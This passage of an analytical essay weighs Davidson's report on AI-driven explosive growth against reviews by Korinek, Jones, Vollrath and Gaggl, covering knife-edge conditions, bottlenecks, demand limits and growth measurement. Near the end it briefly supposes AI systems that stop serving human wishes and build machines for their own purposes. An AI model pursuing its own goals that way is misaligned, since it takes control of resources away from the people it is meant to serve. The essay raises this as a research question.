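Korinek did not find the objection convincing on its own. He replied that any theory that makes predictions has to impose restrictions on a chaotic world, and that Newtonian physics imposes very strict ones. He judged restrictions by whether they are plausible and fit the evidence. He thought Davidson's treatment was reasonably balanced but wanted a stronger warning that the underlying relationships might not be stable.

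Davidson discusses one model that avoids the problem. In a 2020 paper, Pietro Peretto assumed increasing returns to research, which would normally make growth accelerate. In his model, however, new firms keep entering the market and spread research more thinly, which holds growth steady. Davidson found some of the model's implications implausible: the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. Still, the model made him think exponential growth was slightly more likely, because it showed that market forces might keep an economy on what looks like a knife edge.

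Knife edges also matter little in practice for a forecast to 2100. In the simple equation dX/dt = sX^γ, growth is exponential only when γ is exactly 1, and a small departure from 1 completely changes the very long run. Within a century, though, it makes almost no difference. An economy that starts at 3% growth would be growing at about 3.1% a century later if γ were 1.01, and at about 2.9% if γ were 0.99.

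Davidson says that the knife-edge argument mostly led him to expect a slowdown and is not a core part of his case for explosive growth. The models he found most convincing produce exponential growth from an exponentially growing population, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow. Rejecting the argument would therefore do more to restore confidence in steady growth than to remove the main reason for expecting 30% growth.

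### What the doubt does to the probability

If growth laws can fail without warning, forecasts of about 3% growth until 2100 are unreliable too, because they depend on the pattern since 1900 continuing. As Davidson points out, distrusting every growth model is therefore no reason to rule out explosive growth.

This is a stronger defense of his claim that explosive growth is possible than of his central estimate of about 30%. Someone might accept 30% if existing growth models are broadly right but see a 40% chance that none of them holds. If explosive growth has a 5% chance in that case, the overall probability falls to 20%. The chance that no model holds would have to exceed 80% to bring the overall probability below 10%, or exceed two-thirds if explosive growth were impossible in that case.

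## How the other reviewers judged the report

Three other economists reviewed the report and disagreed about its main conclusion. Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University thought growth of 30% "very unlikely", mainly because slow tasks would hold back the rest of the economy. Dietrich Vollrath of the University of Houston put the probability of such growth at about 0%, even if AI could replace people in every task, because people would work less and spend more on things that are hard to make efficiently. Paul Gaggl of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte thought a few decades of such growth conceivable. Gaggl's review is unsigned, but Davidson attributes it to him in Appendix H.

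The other three reviewers discussed here read the final version, whereas Korinek read a draft that Davidson then changed. Jones particularly praised the report's clarity about accumulable inputs, which Davidson had emphasized more in response to Korinek. Open Philanthropy asked Vollrath, but not Korinek, for a probability of explosive growth given AI that can replace humans in all tasks. Jones chose not to give one. This comparison covers four of the eight published reviews and leaves out those by Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel.

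### What past growth can show

Davidson had argued that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, another tenfold rise should not seem absurd. Jones replied that the ratio depends too much on the starting figure. If growth was once 0.03%, the same reasoning makes 300% growth plausible, and if it was once zero, it makes any rate plausible. In his view, history firmly supports a rise of about three percentage points.

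Davidson agreed that he should not rely heavily on the ratio. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, since nobody had yet seen growth rise by more than about 0.3 percentage points. That is a fair answer to anyone who rules out 30% growth from the start, but it gives no reason to think 30% growth is likely.

Jones also calculated that 25 years of 30% growth would make people about 1,000 times richer (the figure is closer to 700), whereas average income in the United States today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation. Davidson replied that much of humanity's past progress had gone into feeding more people instead of making each person richer, and Jones accepted that he might have overstated the comparison.

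Vollrath used an example similar to Korinek's giant animals. His daughter tripled in weight in her first year, and at that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed just over 100. Vollrath drew a different lesson from this than Korinek did. He trusted theory more than curves, because biologists can explain why children stop growing and economists have plausible accounts of what drives growth. He therefore wanted the report to start from growth of 1–4% and argue for any departure from it. Korinek distrusted both the models and the curves, which leaves less reason to treat 1–4% as the safe assumption.

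Korinek and Vollrath also disagreed about knife-edge conditions. Korinek had defended them as a normal feature of any theory that makes predictions, but Vollrath denied that the best current models need them. In these "semi-endogenous" models, ideas get harder to find, and growth depends on the size of the research workforce. If population growth slows, productivity growth should slow too, without any parameter having to take an exact value.

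### When half the economy becomes infinitely productive

Jones based most of his case on bottlenecks. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine, yet such feats now add little to GDP because corn has become so cheap. The number of calculations a computer can do for a given cost has grown by more than 30% a year, but economic growth has not sped up. People spend a growing share of their income on things that improve slowly, such as medical care.

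He doubted that even automating every task would be enough for explosive growth, since more machines do not always produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars could replace drivers, but doubling the number of cars would not get anyone across town faster. Faster travel would take new inventions, and inventions often depend on slow experiments. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for someone to build one.

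Jones also wrote in 2021 that machine learning was nowhere close to taking over general cognitive work. That claim is less convincing now that AI labs use AI to speed up their own research, but his point about waiting for experiments does not depend on it.

The sharpest disagreement was over a number. Jones said that if AI did half of all tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated that output would rise fourfold. The usual equation for this problem is

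Y = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here X₁ is the output of the half that AI takes over, X₂ is the output of the other half, and Y is total output. All three start at 1. ρ (rho) describes how well one half can make up for a shortage in the other. The halves are perfect substitutes when ρ is 1, and each limits what the other can contribute when ρ is below zero.

If ρ is negative and X₁ grows without limit, X₁^ρ shrinks to zero and total output approaches (½)^(1/ρ). With Davidson's value of −½, this is (½)^(−2), or 4. With ρ = −1, it is 2. For output to rise by only 50%, ρ must be about −1.7. Jones did not say which value he used. With ρ = −1, he would also get a 50% rise if AI took over a third of the economy instead of half.

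The same equation shows how long 30% growth could last and how much of the economy AI would have to take over to sustain it for a decade.

| ρ | Output after half the tasks become infinitely productive | Years of 30% growth this allows | Share of tasks needed for ten years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −½ | 4 times as large | 5.3 | 73% |
| −1 | 2 times | 2.6 | 93% |
| −1.7 | 1.5 times | 1.5 | 99% |

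Even Davidson's fourfold rise in output is far less than the almost 14-fold rise that a decade of 30% annual growth would produce. But the calculation assumes that the half of the economy that isn't automated stays the same. If workers moved there from the automated half and doubled its output, every figure in the second column would double. Davidson also expected AI systems to move on to new work that people would value highly, such as research into how to live much longer.

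Jones objected that prices would fall as soon as output rose, so there would be no delay during which growth could be fast. This does not answer Davidson, because output in the equation still quadruples on the way to its limit, however quickly prices adjust.

By the end of the exchange, Jones and Davidson were closer than "very unlikely" suggests. Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible, and that is almost as long as Davidson's criterion in Appendix G requires.

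Korinek did not discuss slow tasks in his review, although his condition allows for them, since a task that only people can do depends on an input that does not accumulate. He was more explicit in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, an early 2024 article that draws on interviews with him and Jones. If only humans could produce certain goods, Korinek said, those goods would become relatively more expensive, provided that humans remained in control. Jones accepted that robots with human-level physical and mental abilities could bring "really rapid growth and higher standards of living". He had already conceded in his review that automating everything might in theory change the path of growth, so he was clarifying his view more than changing it.

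### Who would resist, and who would catch up

Jones also expected politics to slow growth. Doubling productivity every two and a half years would make aircraft, businesses and professional skills obsolete quickly, and their owners would fight to protect them. Doctors and lawyers might block AI services, and governments would be slow to replace unionised staff. Davidson agreed that resistance could cause significant delays. But he argued that if even one region allowed full automation, its economy would grow explosively until others copied it or it came to dominate world output. Korinek did not raise this obstacle in his review.

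Davidson suggested an easier route to fast growth, in which AI would let everyone live as some rich people already do. World output per person was about $10,000 a year, and some people consumed more than $1 million. Closing that gap would require a hundredfold increase, which takes 18 years at 30% annual growth.

Jones thought this was a different argument from the one in the report, which he had taken to be about the most advanced economies. Poor countries often fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and Davidson had not explained how AI would solve those problems. Davidson replied that skills matter too. Highly skilled people who move to poor countries usually earn almost as much there as in rich ones, which suggests that plentiful skilled AI work could raise incomes considerably, though he did not estimate by how much.

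### Whether people would want so much more

Vollrath's objections apply even if AI can do everything. His first was that people would work less. If productivity grew by 30% a year and only a third of the gain reached wages, living standards would still double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would be four times better off by 35. Many people would retire early or work 15 hours a week. If they cut back enough, GWP might not rise at all.

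The labour and capital used in production would have to shrink by about 23% every year to cancel 30% productivity growth. If working hours shrank at that rate, a 40-hour week would fall to under three hours after a decade.

Davidson replied that human working hours would hardly matter to output once AI-controlled robots did the work. Vollrath thought this would probably be true eventually, but said people might then choose to own fewer machines, since a family can use only so many robot servants. Vollrath's first objection therefore has little force in the case Open Philanthropy had asked him about, where AI replaces people in all tasks, and he is left with a claim about how much people want.

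Vollrath developed that claim with two products. If product A improves much faster than product B, and people want some of both, they spend a shrinking share of their income on A as it gets cheaper. Overall growth then falls towards the growth rate of B. This is Jones's bottleneck seen from the buyer's side, and the same equation describes it. If spending starts out evenly divided, A doubles every year, B never improves and ρ is −1, total growth is 33% in the first year, 20% in the second, 11% in the third and below 1% by the seventh.

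Growth could stay high if AI improved every product quickly or kept inventing new ones that people wanted. Vollrath doubted that AI would improve every product quickly. He did not want a faster, more efficient dinner with his wife, and he expected people to pay extra for things made slowly by hand. Korinek was more hopeful about new products, and told Understanding AI that much of the growth from very advanced AI would probably come from better quality and new goods.

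Davidson's best reply again concerned people who are still poor. Average income worldwide was about a sixth of the American average, so catching up would make the world economy six times larger before demand in rich countries became a limit. Vollrath called this a good counter-argument. He noted that at 30% growth everyone would soon be rich enough for his objection to apply, though he allowed that this might still be 100 years away. At 30% growth, a sixfold rise takes just under seven years, so catching up with the average American would not by itself sustain a decade of explosive growth.

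Vollrath was less impressed by comparisons with billionaires. Jeff Bezos does not own 60,000 times as many refrigerators as Vollrath does. Bezos invests most of his income and probably spends much of the rest on things like hand-made suits, which people value partly because they take so much work to make.

Health was harder to fit into Vollrath's argument. He agreed that people would always want more of it, unlike butlers, and so might keep building robots to do medical research. He was also open to productivity levelling off only at 100 or 1,000 times its present level. At 30% a year, a hundredfold rise takes nearly 18 years, which is ample time for explosive growth as Davidson defines it. Given these concessions, Vollrath's probability of about 0% looks too low, although he did not revise it in the exchange.

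He gave explosive growth in productivity a much higher probability, perhaps 20%. He thought the best argument for it was automated research. If the stock of AI doing research grew by 20% a year, while the number of human researchers could grow by only 2%, productivity might grow about ten times as fast as before.

Vollrath and Korinek both thought technology could take off while measured GWP did not, but for different reasons. In Vollrath's case, people are rich enough to work less and buy inefficient things, so flat GWP reflects their prosperity. In Korinek's, GWP leaves out much of what AI systems absorb, and people may even become poorer. GWP alone could not distinguish the two cases. Shorter working weeks would suggest Vollrath's, while soaring energy use by machines and higher household energy bills would suggest Korinek's.

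### How long explosive growth could last

Gaggl spent about seven hours on the report and thought its assessment reasonable. Like Vollrath, he favoured models in which ideas get harder to find, and he compared research to catching fish in a large but finite pond. He thought AI might keep finding ideas at a high rate even if people were still needed to make physical goods. He did not know whether growth would then exceed 30%, but he saw no reason to rule it out. His view is more optimistic than the later survey by Trammell and Korinek, where automated research alone causes lasting acceleration only if ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

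Gaggl was more doubtful about how long such growth could continue, because there would be little reason to produce more once everyone had all they could use. He used the yearly rise in Bill Gates's wealth, about $4 billion, to estimate the most a person could consume in a year. World output per person was about $23,000 in 2017. At 30% growth, it would reach $4 billion in 46 years, or about 56 years if the population also rose to 100 billion. At 2% growth, it would take 600 to 800 years.

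A rise in wealth is a poor measure of consumption, as Vollrath's remarks about Bezos suggest. But the estimate does not depend much on the ceiling. If people wanted no more than $1 million a year, 30% growth could still continue for about 14 years. Davidson suggested that better technology might raise the ceiling further. Gaggl agreed that growth might continue for many reasons, but said people might come to want more variety instead, which could make them happier without raising GWP.

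The calculation assumes that humans own everything AI produces and that the economy exists to serve them. Gaggl questioned this himself and credited Korinek with interesting work on the subject. He asked why AI systems that generated the ideas behind explosive growth would keep doing what humans wanted, or pursue growth at all.

The answer matters for both Vollrath's argument and Gaggl's. If machines built more machines for their own purposes, as they could in Korinek's model of artificially intelligent agents, a limit on how many robots a family wants would not restrain them.

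Gaggl and Korinek had both studied ways to steer innovation towards technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. Gaggl thought that if full automation could make everyone extremely rich within a few decades, it might be better to let it happen and redistribute income during the transition. He stressed that this depends on how confident people can be of that outcome.

### Related work by the remaining reviewers

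The other four reviewers have written about the same questions elsewhere. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) divides the inputs to production into hardware (physical labour, machines and computing power) and software (human thinking and AI). It treats the two as essential and complementary, so unlimited intelligence could not produce unlimited output without more hardware. This is a bottleneck of the kind Jones described, but it is easier to overcome because an economy can accumulate machines and chips.

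Garfinkel's doubts are closer to Korinek's. In the discussion of his 2020 post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he wrote that the past ten thousand years seemed too complex and varied for a model with one variable and a few stable parameters. Korinek suspected that several unrelated processes had produced what looks like a single curve.

Trammell writes in *Second Wave Endogenous Growth Models and Automation* that, as far as he knows, people in the effective altruism community who have used a growth model to predict the impact of advanced AI have almost always chosen a semi-endogenous one. His examples include Davidson's report, an early draft of a paper by Aschenbrenner and his own survey with Korinek. Growth theorists have another leading approach, which he calls second-wave endogenous. Gaggl and Vollrath's agreement that automated research could greatly speed up productivity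 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because both reasoned from the same family of models.

Trammell has also returned to Korinek's question about what growth measures. In an interview for Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, he says that real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians build it by chaining yearly changes in the output of very different goods, weighted by what people spend on them. A new good has no earlier output to compare with, so the more an AI boom consists of new goods, the less we can learn from a growth rate of 30% about how much better off people are. The 2025 revision of his survey with Korinek gives no probability that AI will transform growth.
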